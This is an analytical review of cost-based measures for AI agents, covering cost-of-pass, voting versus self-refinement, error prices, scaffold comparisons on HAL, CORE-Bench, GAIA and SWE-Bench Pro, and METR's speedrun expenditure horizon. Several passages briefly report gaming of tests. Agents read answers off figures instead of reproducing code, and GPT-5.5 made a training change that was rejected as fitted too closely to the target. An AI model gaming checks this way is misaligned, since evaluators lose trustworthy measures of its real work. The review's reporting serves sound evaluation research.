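The frontier also doesn't show how much worse an enhancement makes things. It includes the plain models as well as the enhanced ones, so a buyer can always ignore the enhancement, and the result can't fall below 0%. An enhancement that doubled accuracy at three times the price would get the same 0% as one that used extra tokens without raising accuracy at all.

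This argument may not apply to self-refinement, because its attempts are not independent. A rewrite may solve a problem that the model would almost never solve from scratch. But its best result, a 24.9% gain on GPQA Diamond, depends on very few questions. With 128 questions in the sample, each one that goes to the expert adds $58/128, or 45 cents, to the average, and the models' own fees are tiny by comparison. The best single model of the six, Llama-3.1-405B, had a frontier of $10.43, or about 23 questions that it never solved. The frontier for all six together can't be higher than that, so a 24.9% gain is at most $2.60, and all of it comes from five questions at most. By the same reasoning, TALE-EP's 66.6% gain on GSM8K comes from three questions at most.

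A few of those could be luck. A model that guesses at random among GPQA's four options has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight runs. If self-refinement only made a model replace its usual wrong answer with a random guess, it would still often turn an unsolved question into one that counts as solved.

### Self-refinement at equal token cost

A better test of self-refinement is to compare it with a simpler method that uses the same number of tokens. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared it with majority voting, using three Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500.

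Mirzaei generated 16 independent solutions for every question. He repeatedly drew smaller sets from these 16 to calculate the accuracy and token use of voting with any number of solutions up to 16, which gave a curve of accuracy against tokens. He then counted the tokens each other method generated, including those in its critiques, and compared its accuracy with the curve at the same token count.

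Self-refinement with three rounds of criticism scored 3.6 to 6.3 points lower than voting would have for the same number of tokens, across all six combinations of model and test. Three of the six differences remained significant after a correction for testing several methods at once. On MATH-500, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.7% with self-refinement, using 2,627 tokens a question. Voting would have scored 73.0% with the same number of tokens, and a single ordinary answer scored 66.7% with only 543. Self-refinement did no better than a single answer in any of the six combinations, although it used about five or six times as many tokens.

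None of the other methods reliably beat voting at equal cost either. Best-of-N draws eight solutions and asks the model to choose the best. Mirzaei compared this with voting among the same eight solutions. Voting scored 5 to 17 points higher for the two smaller models. For the largest, the difference was 2 points or less and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Letting a model judge its own work may well stop hurting accuracy in larger models, but rewriting still did worse than voting at the largest size he tested. These models are small by current standards, and both tests are mathematics, so the result may not carry over to an agent that can run its code and see what fails.

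Voting wins this comparison but loses the one by Erol and colleagues because Mirzaei fixed the number of tokens and looked for the most accurate way to use them, while Erol and colleagues' measure, cost-of-pass, also allows the buyer to use fewer tokens. On GSM8K, voting over 16 solutions instead of using one raised the smallest model's accuracy from 70.1% to 80.9%, but it also raised the tokens per correct answer from about 420 to about 5,900. Whether the extra tokens are wasteful depends on what happens to the wrong answers.

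### Answers that nobody can check

Dividing C by R gives the price of a correct answer only if someone can recognise a correct answer at no cost. Otherwise the buyer doesn't know when to stop. Erol and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to answer multiple-choice questions at random. On GPQA Diamond its cost-of-pass was about $0.0002, while that of the best real model, with the expert as fallback, was $8.07. But to use the random answers, a person would already have to know the right ones. Erol and colleagues suggest remedies such as shuffling the options and requiring the same answer each time, or adding a penalty for failed attempts.

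Extra attempts lose most of their value without a way to recognise correct answers. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, compared ways of choosing among up to 10,000 samples from two Llama models. The share of problems with at least one correct solution eventually passed 95%, but the success rates of voting and of a trained model that scores each solution levelled off at around 100 samples.

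Programming tests are a partial solution, since they cost little to run and catch many errors. But on HumanEval, some programs from the cheaper models passed the sample tests and failed the final ones. Escalation then stopped too early, which made it less accurate than GPT-4 alone. A developer also can't measure this error rate once and rely on it afterwards. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), stronger models more often produce wrong outputs that pass a fixed set of checks, and adding more AI judges can make results worse if the judges miss the same errors.

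If a person has to check the answers, C should include the cost of checking, which can make voting cheaper per correct answer. If each check costs $1, the model that is right 80% of the time at 1 cent an attempt costs $1.01/0.8, or $1.26, per correct answer without voting. With a vote of three, the person checks only the winning answer, and the cost falls to $1.03/0.896, or $1.15. Voting is cheaper once a check costs more than about 16 cents.

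### A costly error reverses the verdict

Cost-of-pass also excludes any cost of a failure beyond the wasted tokens. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) adds a price of error, the amount a user would pay to avoid one mistake. The expected cost of a question is the cost of the attempt plus the price of error times the chance of a mistake. The paper includes similar prices for delay and for declining to answer.

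Suppose that nobody checks the answers of the same model, and that each wrong one causes $1 of damage:

- One attempt: 1 cent + 20% × $1 = 21 cents a question
- A vote of three: 3 cents + 10.4% × $1 = 13.4 cents a question

Voting made a correct answer 2.7 times as expensive when failures cost only tokens. Here, where mistakes have a cost beyond tokens, voting cuts the total cost by more than a third. The total cost is the same with or without voting when a mistake costs 2/0.096 cents, or about 21 cents.

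The HumanEval results show a similar reversal. Escalation costs 0.16 cents per problem and fails on 15% of problems, while warming costs 1.5 cents and fails on 6.8%. Escalation is far cheaper per correct answer, but warming is the better choice if a faulty program does more than about 16 cents of damage. Warming is better than LATS however much an error costs, because LATS was both more expensive and less accurate.

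Zellinger and Thomson also found low break-even points in their own tests of cascades, in which a small model answers a question or, if its confidence is low, passes it to a large one. Using the large model alone was often better once a mistake cost as little as 10 cents. In a worked example, they use malpractice payouts to estimate that an error in a medical diagnosis costs about $333, which makes accuracy far more important than the price of tokens for such work.

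When checks are imperfect, every extra attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) modelled this for programming problems. Even when computation was free, the best number of attempts was three or fewer. When a wrong answer that passed the tests did ten times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number was zero for almost all the models, meaning it was better not to use them.

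Using a single price for every error is still a simplification. *UtilityBench* (2026) gives each question its own cost for a wrong answer, so two models with the same accuracy can differ in value if one makes more expensive mistakes.

### Changing prices

Unlike points and time horizons, cost per success changes when a supplier changes its prices. In April 2024, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, while the newer version cost $10 and $30. Running warming on all of HumanEval cost $3.88 with the older version and $2.45 with the newer one, and the cost of running LATS fell from $360 to $134.50.

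Kapoor and colleagues think this is a good reason for scientists who compare models to avoid dollars, but not for buyers, who want today's price. Technical substitutes for price, such as parameter counts, can mislead buyers. In June 2024, for example, one supplier charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B, though the two use about the same number of parameters per token.

If all token prices fell by the same factor, the systems would rank the same by cost per success, but the break-even points would fall. With tokens at a tenth of the price, the vote of three would pay off once a mistake cost 2 cents instead of 21. Expensive enhancements therefore become easier to justify as models get cheaper, provided the cost of a mistake stays the same.

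The results also depend on the expert's fee. When Erol and colleagues used Indian wages, the fee for a GPQA question fell from $58 to at most $29, and the results shifted slightly towards small, cheap models because handing a failed question to the expert cost less. Voting looks much better if the scarce resource is time, since the votes can run in parallel and take about as long as one attempt.

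### Problems that nothing else solves

The frontier measures only the money an enhancement saves. Suppose an enhanced model solved a GPQA question that every other model had failed, but needed $60 of tokens. The frontier would not move, because the expert charges $58. If the tokens cost $57, the enhancement would be credited with one dollar. That is reasonable when an expert can answer the question. For an unsolved research problem there may be no such expert, and the value of a first solution has little to do with anyone's hourly rate.

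AlphaCode, an older system for programming contests, shows how much the measures can differ. According to Kapoor and colleagues, when it could submit ten of its programs, it solved close to 0% of problems with one attempt each, over 15% with a thousand and over 30% with a million. Going from a thousand attempts to a million roughly doubled the share of problems solved, but multiplied the number of attempts per solved problem by about 500. Someone with many similar problems to solve would stop at a thousand attempts or earlier, while someone who needed one particular problem solved and had no other way to solve it might pay for a million.

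## Changing the scaffold on a fixed model: accuracy against cost

A new scaffold usually changes both the share of tasks a model completes and the price of each attempt. Researchers who change only the scaffold therefore get two differences, and one can favor the new scaffold while the other favors the old one.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a large public collection of such results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total. Most of the benchmarks had a scaffold designed for that kind of task. On three of them, the team also ran a generalist scaffold, with the same tools and prompts on all three.

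The specialised scaffold was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. But the generalist scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. The team dropped a third specialised scaffold after finding that its prompt contained real examples from the customer service test, a leak that would otherwise have looked like a gain from the scaffold.

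The paper's most striking cost difference can't be attributed to the scaffold alone, because the model changed too. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, Claude Sonnet 4 in the Browser-Use scaffold cost $1,577 and GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold cost $171, with accuracies two points apart. Claude models generally did better in Browser-Use, while OpenAI's did better in SeeAct.

### How to read a plot of accuracy against cost

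HAL plots each agent with cost on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, so the best agents are towards the top left. One agent dominates another if it is at least as accurate, costs no more, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. If only accuracy and cost matter, nobody has a reason to choose a dominated agent, whatever their budget.

The leaderboard's pages for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code* give results for one model in three scaffolds on the 45 tasks of CORE-Bench Hard.

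| Scaffold, with Claude Opus 4.5 | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAL generalist | 33.3% | $127 | $8.49 |
| CORE-Agent | 42.2% | $169 | $8.89 |
| Claude Code | 77.8% | $87 | $2.49 |

Claude Code dominates the other two scaffolds. Neither of those dominates the other, because CORE-Agent solved four more tasks but cost $42 more. Someone choosing between them would have to decide whether each extra solved task was worth about $10.

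The frontier is the line through the best agents at each budget. Kapoor and colleagues draw it with straight segments because a buyer can mix two agents. Giving each agent half the tasks produces, on average, a cost and an accuracy midway between the two. The frontier starts at zero cost and zero accuracy because a buyer can also leave tasks undone. Running Claude Code on half of the CORE-Bench tasks and skipping the rest would solve about 39% of all the tasks for $44, which is both more accurate and cheaper than the generalist.

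On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier for a given benchmark, and the most expensive run was on it for only one of the nine benchmarks.

The frontier also depends on how one measures cost. Claude Opus 4.1 was on it for three of eight benchmarks when cost was measured in tokens, but for only one when it was measured in dollars. Token prices matter less when the model stays the same, but they still affect the comparison because providers charge less for cached text, which the model has recently processed, and some scaffolds use caching much more than others. According to the leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, HAL's dollar figures ignore this discount, which puts scaffolds that use it at a disadvantage.

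### Claude Code on CORE-Bench

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the HAL team's account from December 2025, reports that switching to the Claude Code scaffold raised Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 78%. Correcting the grading then raised it to 95%. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher from outside the team, submitted the scaffold.

The grading had been too strict on eight tasks, for example marking some answers wrong over tiny rounding differences and rejecting valid readings of ambiguous questions. The team accepted those answers after checking them by hand, and removed a ninth task because its data were no longer online. Only the first 36 points are a gain from the scaffold, with a 95% margin of error of about 19 points, because each scaffold was run once on 45 tasks. The 95% score isn't comparable with the 42% score, which comes from the old grading.

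Claude Code did not help every model:

| Model | CORE-Agent: solved, cost per success | Claude Code: solved, cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2%, $8.89 | 77.8%, $2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4%, $4.62 | 62.2%, $2.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3%, $6.70 | 46.7%, $3.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1%, $17.93 | 42.2%, $17.46 |

With Opus 4.1, Claude Code solved four fewer tasks than CORE-Agent and cost $81 less, so neither scaffold was better on both accuracy and cost. The team was unsure why Opus 4.5 gained so much from Claude Code. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weaker models and hinder stronger ones. METR found no advantage for Claude Code with Opus 4.5 on its time-horizon tasks.

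A corrected version of the test makes the scaffold's effect look much smaller. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found errors in 15 of the original tasks and shortcuts to the answer in 20. Their revised test has 39 tasks, ten of them new. On it, Opus 4.5 scored 89.7% in Claude Code and 82.1% in CORE-Agent, a difference of three tasks. Claude Code also had the advantage of extended thinking, which was off in CORE-Agent. Since the tasks and the grading both changed, it is hard to say how much of the original 36-point difference came from faults in the old test.

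Other models gave very different results on the revised test. Opus 4.6 did best in CORE-Agent, where it solved all 39 tasks, compared with 36 in Claude Code. GPT-5.4 did by far its worst in CORE-Agent, solving only 51.3% of tasks, compared with 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex scaffold.

A possible reason, based on the run records, is that models in CORE-Agent more often abandoned a paper's own code and read the answer off a figure. GPT-5.4 took its answer from a figure in 56% of CORE-Agent runs, compared with 1% of Codex runs. Agents succeeded 95% of the time when they repaired the original code and 68% of the time when they rewrote it from scratch. The difference was about as large on the 26 tasks where agents tried both, so it does not come only from agents rewriting the hardest programs.

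Scaffolds with equal scores can also differ in which tasks they solve. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, but 12 of the 39 tasks were solved in only one of the two. Choosing the best scaffold for each task would have given 100%. But nobody knows the best one in advance, and some of that gain would also come from running the same scaffold several times.

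### A hundredfold price difference, converted into years

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed an enlarged set of HAL results covering 18 models. They drew a separate frontier for each scaffold and compared their costs at the same accuracy. In the strongest cases, a specialised scaffold matched a generalist scaffold's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

They then expressed this saving in time. The price of a given level of AI performance typically falls about tenfold a year, so the conversion is:

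years = log(price ratio) ÷ log(yearly fall in price)

A ratio of 100 gives log 100/log 10, or two years. Like the earlier conversions into months, this figure depends on the assumed pace. If prices fell fivefold a year, the same saving would be worth 2.9 years.

The hundredfold figure does not isolate the effect of the scaffold, because each scaffold's frontier passes through whichever models do best at each price. The two costs being compared may therefore come from different models. The ratio also depends on the accuracy chosen for the comparison, especially if the two curves cross.

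Suppose, for example, that scaffold A solves 40% of tasks at $1 a task and 50% at $10, while scaffold B solves 20% at $1 and 70% at $10. If both keep gaining at a steady rate with the logarithm of spending, the costs are:

| Accuracy wanted | Cost per task with A | Cost per task with B | Cheaper scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | $1.58 | $2.75 | A, by a factor of 1.7 |
| 45% | $3.16 | $3.16 | neither |
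| 50% | $10 | $3.98 | B, by a factor of 2.5 |
| 60% | $100 | $6.31 | B, by a factor of 16 |
| 70% | $1,000 | $10 | B, by a factor of 100 |

Replacing A with B is worth two years of falling prices to someone who needs 70% accuracy, but it cancels three months of falling prices for someone who needs only 42%. B's accuracy is 20 percentage points lower than A's at $1 and 20 points higher at $10. Averaging those differences gives zero, which is wrong at both budgets, so a single number makes sense only with a stated budget or accuracy. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that some real scaffolds are better at low budgets and others at high ones, and they see some evidence of this in their frontiers.

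To hold the model fixed, they also drew an arrow from each model's result in the generalist scaffold to its result in another scaffold. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, the specialised scaffold consistently made models cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, the test for AI assistants, switching to Open Deep Research made some models cheaper and more accurate, while others became less accurate, more expensive or both. The average change on GAIA would therefore be a poor guide for choosing a scaffold for a particular model.

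Gundlach and colleagues also used a regression to ask whether models or scaffolds matter more:

log-odds of the score = benchmark term + b × log(cost) + model or scaffold term + error

The benchmark and the cost alone explained about 52% of the variation in scores (adjusted R² of 0.519, which corrects for the number of terms). Adding a term for each scaffold raised that share more than adding a term for each model did.

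That conclusion is narrower than it sounds. Stronger models tend to cost more, so the cost term accounts for part of the difference between models before the model terms are added. In addition, most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. The equation gives each benchmark one fixed adjustment, so the scaffold terms can reflect anything else unusual about that benchmark.

The choice of baseline matters most. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains against HAL's generalist scaffold, which can already search the web and run code. They note that many scaffolds would look far better against a baseline that could not use tools. Adding such a weak scaffold to the regression would also increase the share of variation that scaffolds explain, even if the models and other scaffolds stayed the same.

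### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

HAL's comparisons come from a leaderboard, where most scaffolds ran on only some of the tests. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran every combination of three scaffolds and five models on the same questions, and registered hypotheses before collecting the data. He used 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts per question and the models' reasoning modes switched off.

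One scaffold was ReAct, the simple loop of actions and results. In planner-actor-rater, one copy of the model plans, another acts, and a third either accepts the answer or sends it back. In planner-executor, the model writes a plan without tools, then carries it out in a fresh prompt. The table gives accuracy and cost per correct answer on the harder questions.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
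|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4%, $0.83 | 42.6%, $0.65 | 22.5%, $0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3%, $0.82 | 62.0%, $1.20 | 59.7%, $1.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8%, $0.57 | 69.8%, $0.86 | 65.5%, $0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4%, $0.49 | 75.2%, $0.41 | 86.0%, $0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4%, $0.51 | 77.9%, $0.51 | 82.2%, $0.29 |

With Gemini, planner-executor dominates both other scaffolds. It also dominates both with GPT-5.5, but the interval for its 5.8-point lead over ReAct includes zero. With Haiku, planner-executor is the least accurate of the three.

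The Haiku results also show why the straight segments of the frontier matter. ReAct is cheaper per attempt than planner-actor-rater and more accurate than planner-executor, so neither one dominates it. But a buyer who sent 89% of the questions to planner-actor-rater and the rest to planner-executor would pay the same as for ReAct and get about 40% correct answers instead of 31%.

A software defect affected the results for the Claude models. Partway through the study, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that Anthropic's own software library could not read, which caused some attempts to fail. Starace flagged 314 affected attempts, all from Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. The table counts them as wrong answers. When he left them out, the gap between Opus's best and worst scaffolds on the harder questions doubled from 14 points to 28, the largest in the study.

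The 28-point figure may be too high. The error occurred when an agent tried to open a web page whose address had dropped out of its shortened history, which is more likely in a long run. If long runs tend to involve hard questions, excluding the runs with this error makes the planning scaffolds look better than they are. The true gap for Opus is probably between the two figures.

The defect matters even more for someone deciding what to buy. On the harder questions, moving Opus from ReAct to planner-executor gives more correct answers at a higher total cost, and moving on to planner-actor-rater gives a few more at a higher cost still. The price of each additional correct answer is:

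| Change of scaffold, with Opus | Defective attempts counted as wrong | Defective attempts left out |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct to planner-executor | $1.65 | $0.65 |
| Planner-executor to planner-actor-rater | $2.94 | about $11 |

If a correct answer is worth $5, planner-actor-rater is the best choice by the first column and planner-executor is the best by the second. The average cost per correct answer does not show this difference, because for planner-actor-rater it changes only from $0.86 to $0.75.

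The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so comparisons with ReAct measure the tools as well as the scaffold's structure. Comparing the two planning scaffolds avoids this problem. With Gemini, replacing planner-actor-rater with planner-executor raised accuracy by 11 points and cut the cost per correct answer by 44%. With Haiku, the same change cut accuracy nearly in half.

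Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. With the defective attempts excluded, this was true on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gap was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. Opus may have had no room to improve on the easier questions, or the scaffold may matter more when a strong model attempts a hard task, but the data are not enough to tell which.

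Noise alone can produce a small gap between the best and worst of three scores, so small gaps are weak evidence that the scaffolds differ. For GPT-5.5 on the harder questions, the interval for the gap runs from 2 to 13 points, but it could not have gone below zero even if all three scaffolds were equally good. The dollar figures are also approximate, because Starace calculated them from recorded tokens and list prices, and the records omit some charges for web searches.

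### Similar accuracy for half the tokens

On a recent coding test, the choice of scaffold affected cost more than accuracy. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open-weight models in three general scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. Mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and have no such limit.

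| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the best and worst scaffolds were less than two points apart in accuracy. GLM-5.3's token use also hardly changed, at 3.5 to 3.7 million tokens per solved task. But Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in Pi. On a plot of accuracy against tokens per solved task, switching Kimi K3 to Pi moves the point far to the left and slightly down.

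Pi does not quite dominate mini-swe-agent, because Kimi K3 solved ten fewer tasks with Pi. The difference is not statistically significant, and up to half of it may come from a technical fault. Five of Kimi K3's attempts failed because Pi provided a different version of Node from the one the grader used. If the ten-task difference is real, mini-swe-agent used about 80 million extra tokens for each additional task solved, around 60 times Pi's average per solved task, and few buyers would pay that for routine programming.

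The exception is Inkling, whose solve rate was 7.5 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode, far more than chance would explain. The other two models scored close to the test's maximum, which may hide larger differences between Pi and OpenCode.

Dan and colleagues also found that the task accounted for 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. The model's share was about nine times the scaffold's, the reverse of what Gundlach and colleagues found.

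The two results are compatible because they describe different samples and different quantities. Dan and colleagues compared three capable general scaffolds on one nearly solved test and measured only success. Gundlach and colleagues compared a generalist mostly with scaffolds built for particular tests and measured accuracy for a given cost. A scaffold that halves the token bill at the same accuracy would count as an improvement only in the second analysis.

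If Pi's small loss of accuracy is noise and cost falls in proportion to tokens, the saving on Kimi K3 can also be expressed as time. When prices fall tenfold a year, they halve in about 3.6 months, so switching from mini-swe-agent to Pi is worth a little under four months of falling prices.

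## An AI research contest: comparing agents with the cost of human work

A scaffold can cost less than other scaffolds and still cost more than a person would charge for the same work. In July 2026 METR compared agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants train a model with 124 million parameters on eight Nvidia H100 processors until its prediction error on a fixed sample of web text falls to a set level. They can change almost anything else about the training. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes.

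The contest suits a cost comparison because every result is a time rather than a pass or fail, so even small gains can be measured. Progress has also been fairly steady, and some of the ideas have been useful elsewhere. An earlier note by METR (2026) gives the example of Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Muon first appeared in the contest's third record, and the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it.

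### What people spend on a 1% speedup

METR asked two prolific contributors about six of their records. They estimated that the records took 142 hours in total and made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours per 1%. The rate varied a lot. One record took 5 hours and gained 1.3%, while another took 16 hours and gained 0.3%. Most of the hours went into ideas that failed.

METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and discussion behind each record and estimate how many hours of human work it took. This gave about 10 hours per 1%. The model's estimates were too low for the six records from the interviews, so METR multiplied all its estimates by 1.58, which gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

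The correction is based on six records, and its 95% interval is 1.07 to 2.62. The cost of a 1% speedup could therefore be from about $1,600 to $3,900, even if the wage is right. It could also be higher, because the estimate leaves out general thinking time. One contributor estimated his at about 500 hours over the year. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours per record that the two contributors reported.

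### What the agents found for $10,000

METR ran six models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent started from record 78, a time of 85.56 seconds, and could use 32 H100s. It could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the model's tokens and the processor time for experiments. METR had first tried starting from record 12, but found signs that the models had memorized later records from their training data and did not use those runs as evidence.

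Training times vary by chance, so an agent that keeps its best measured time will appear to improve even if it has found no way to speed up training. METR therefore reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. In the reruns, the gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster.

The contest's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth accepting. For example, he rejected a change by GPT-5.5 that froze part of the model just before the model reached the target, because the change was too closely fitted to that target.

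### The expenditure horizon

METR summarises each run with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. If s_A(x) is the agent's speedup after spending x dollars, and s_H(x) is a person's, the horizon is the largest x for which s_A(x) is at least s_H(x). METR assumes people gain a 1% speedup for every $2,500, however much they have already spent.

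Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300. At a rate of 1% per $2,500, people would gain 1.32% for that amount, the same as Opus 4.8 had gained. With $10,000, people would gain 4%, compared with the agent's 1.5%. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300, and the horizons of the four models with real gains ranged from $600 to $3,300. METR considers these amounts small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human labour that has gone into the contest.

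The two curves cross only if the agent's returns fall off faster than people's. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why they might. People can find any improvement, but an agent can find only the easier ones, like a short robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. The share of improvements still to be found is:

λe^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ)e^(−hH)

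Here λ is the share of improvements the agent can find, H and A are the amounts spent on people and on the agent, and h and a are the rates at which each finds improvements per dollar. With no human spending, the share of improvements left unfound can't fall below 1 − λ, however much is spent on the agent. Running the agent twice doesn't double the gain, because the second run searches the same limited set of improvements.

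### Scoring an enhancement by its effect on the horizon

To score an enhancement in this unit, researchers would run the agent with and without it from the same record and compare the two horizons. The result depends on whether the enhancement makes the agent cheaper or lets it find improvements it otherwise couldn't. Suppose an agent can find 20% of the remaining improvements, ten times as fast per dollar as people do. By the formula above, doubling its speed lengthens the horizon by about 20%, while doubling the share it can find to 40% multiplies the horizon by about 2.7.

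The speedrun horizon would also rise little if the agent's runs cost less. People would charge about $3,750 for Opus 4.8's entire 1.5% speedup, so its horizon could not exceed that amount even if the agent found the same changes for free. A scaffold that cut the cost of a run from $10,000 to almost nothing would raise the horizon from $3,300 to $3,750 at most. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its scaffold encouraged wasteful ones. METR expects a better scaffold to cut costs considerably without changing the horizons much.

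The starting code also must not include earlier agents' work. If one agent has already found the easy improvements, the next will have a short horizon however good it is. Record 78 already contained some AI-generated changes, which probably shortened all the horizons. METR ran each model once, so its results don't show how much a horizon varies from run to run. At METR's budget, five runs with an enhancement and five without would cost up to $100,000.

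A larger set of runs gives some idea of a scaffold's effect, though not in dollars. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs of 18 models on a version of the contest limited to the optimiser, the part of training that Muon changed. Each model's score is the share of the gap to the human record that it closed. Kimi K3 closed 52.2% of the gap in a scaffold called prime-agent and 45.8% in one called kimi-code. This is weak evidence that either scaffold is better, because the two runs had different conditions and their scores were almost level after 24 hours.

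The differences between models were much larger. Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap, Opus 4.8 closed 39.4% and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR's study did not include Fable 5 or the other models released around the same time, so its horizons are probably too short for current agents.

### Ten ways to summarise a spending curve

In a companion note, METR compares the expenditure horizon with other ways to turn a curve of score against spending into a single number. Most of the conditions in the last column below come from METR, and the rest follow from the definitions.

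| Measure | What it reports | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | The agent's score at one chosen budget | Always defined, but arbitrary if the score is still rising |
| Score at the plateau | The score once more spending hardly helps | Undefined if the score never levels off |
| Spending at a fixed score | The cost of reaching a chosen score | Undefined if the agent never reaches it |
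| Returns to spending | The gain from each doubling of the budget, or the percentage gain from 1% more spending | No single figure if the curve follows neither pattern |
| Spending-adjusted score | The score after subtracting what the spending was worth | Undefined without an agreed trade-off between score and money |
| Binary time horizon | The human time at which the agent matches people's scores half the time | Undefined if the agent matches them on nearly all tasks or hardly any |
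| Continuous time horizon | The time people would need to reach the agent's score | Undefined if people never reach that score |
| Expenditure horizon | The largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as people | No finite value if the agent is ahead at every budget; unstable if the curves have similar slopes |
| Cost saving | The most that the agent saves compared with paying people for the same score | No finite value if the saving keeps growing |
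| Human-relative cost | The human cost of a chosen score divided by the agent's cost | Undefined unless both can reach the score |

Opus 4.8's score at a fixed cost of $10,000 is a 1.5% speedup. People need about 16 hours for each 1% of speedup, so the agent's continuous time horizon is 24 hours. Its cost of reaching a 2% speedup is undefined because it never reached 2%.

The cost saving is better than the expenditure horizon at detecting an enhancement that makes the agent cheaper. Suppose an agent reaches a 1% speedup for $1,000 and then stops improving. People would charge $2,500 for the same speedup, so the agent saves $1,500, and its expenditure horizon is $2,500. If an enhancement halves the agent's costs, the saving rises to $2,000, but the horizon stays at $2,500.

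Some agents already outperform people too consistently for an expenditure horizon to be measured. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgement, compared models with human experts, whose time it priced at $119 an hour. On four tasks for which it plotted scores against total spending, Claude Opus 5.5 consistently did better than people at lower cost. The curves did not cross within the budgets tested, so there was no horizon to report. Human-relative cost would still work there, provided people can reach the chosen score.

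### Do agents cost more per hour on longer tasks?

Time horizons are usually reported without costs, so a longer horizon could come from spending much more on each task. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) looks for evidence of this in a METR chart of time horizon against spending. It divides the spending at each point by the horizon to get a cost per hour of human work.

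By this method, GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on 2-hour tasks. The cost per task rose from about $10 to $240, a 25-fold increase for a task less than three times as long. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising. He warned that the chart covered few models and that the costs of OpenAI's models looked suspiciously high, perhaps because METR had estimated them from the prices of the older o1.

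Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that an agent may cost more either because it is doing bigger jobs, for which people would also charge more, or because its cost has risen relative to what people would charge. Only the second brings AI closer to being uneconomic. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came without this relative increase. He did not test this on METR's data, and the curves in his article are made up for illustration.

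His distinction applies to the security tests in which GPT-5.3 Codex got five times the token budget and its time horizon became 3.4 times as long. If the agent used the whole budget each time, its spending relative to human cost rose by a factor of 5/3.4, or about 1.5. The rest of the increase in spending went to longer tasks.

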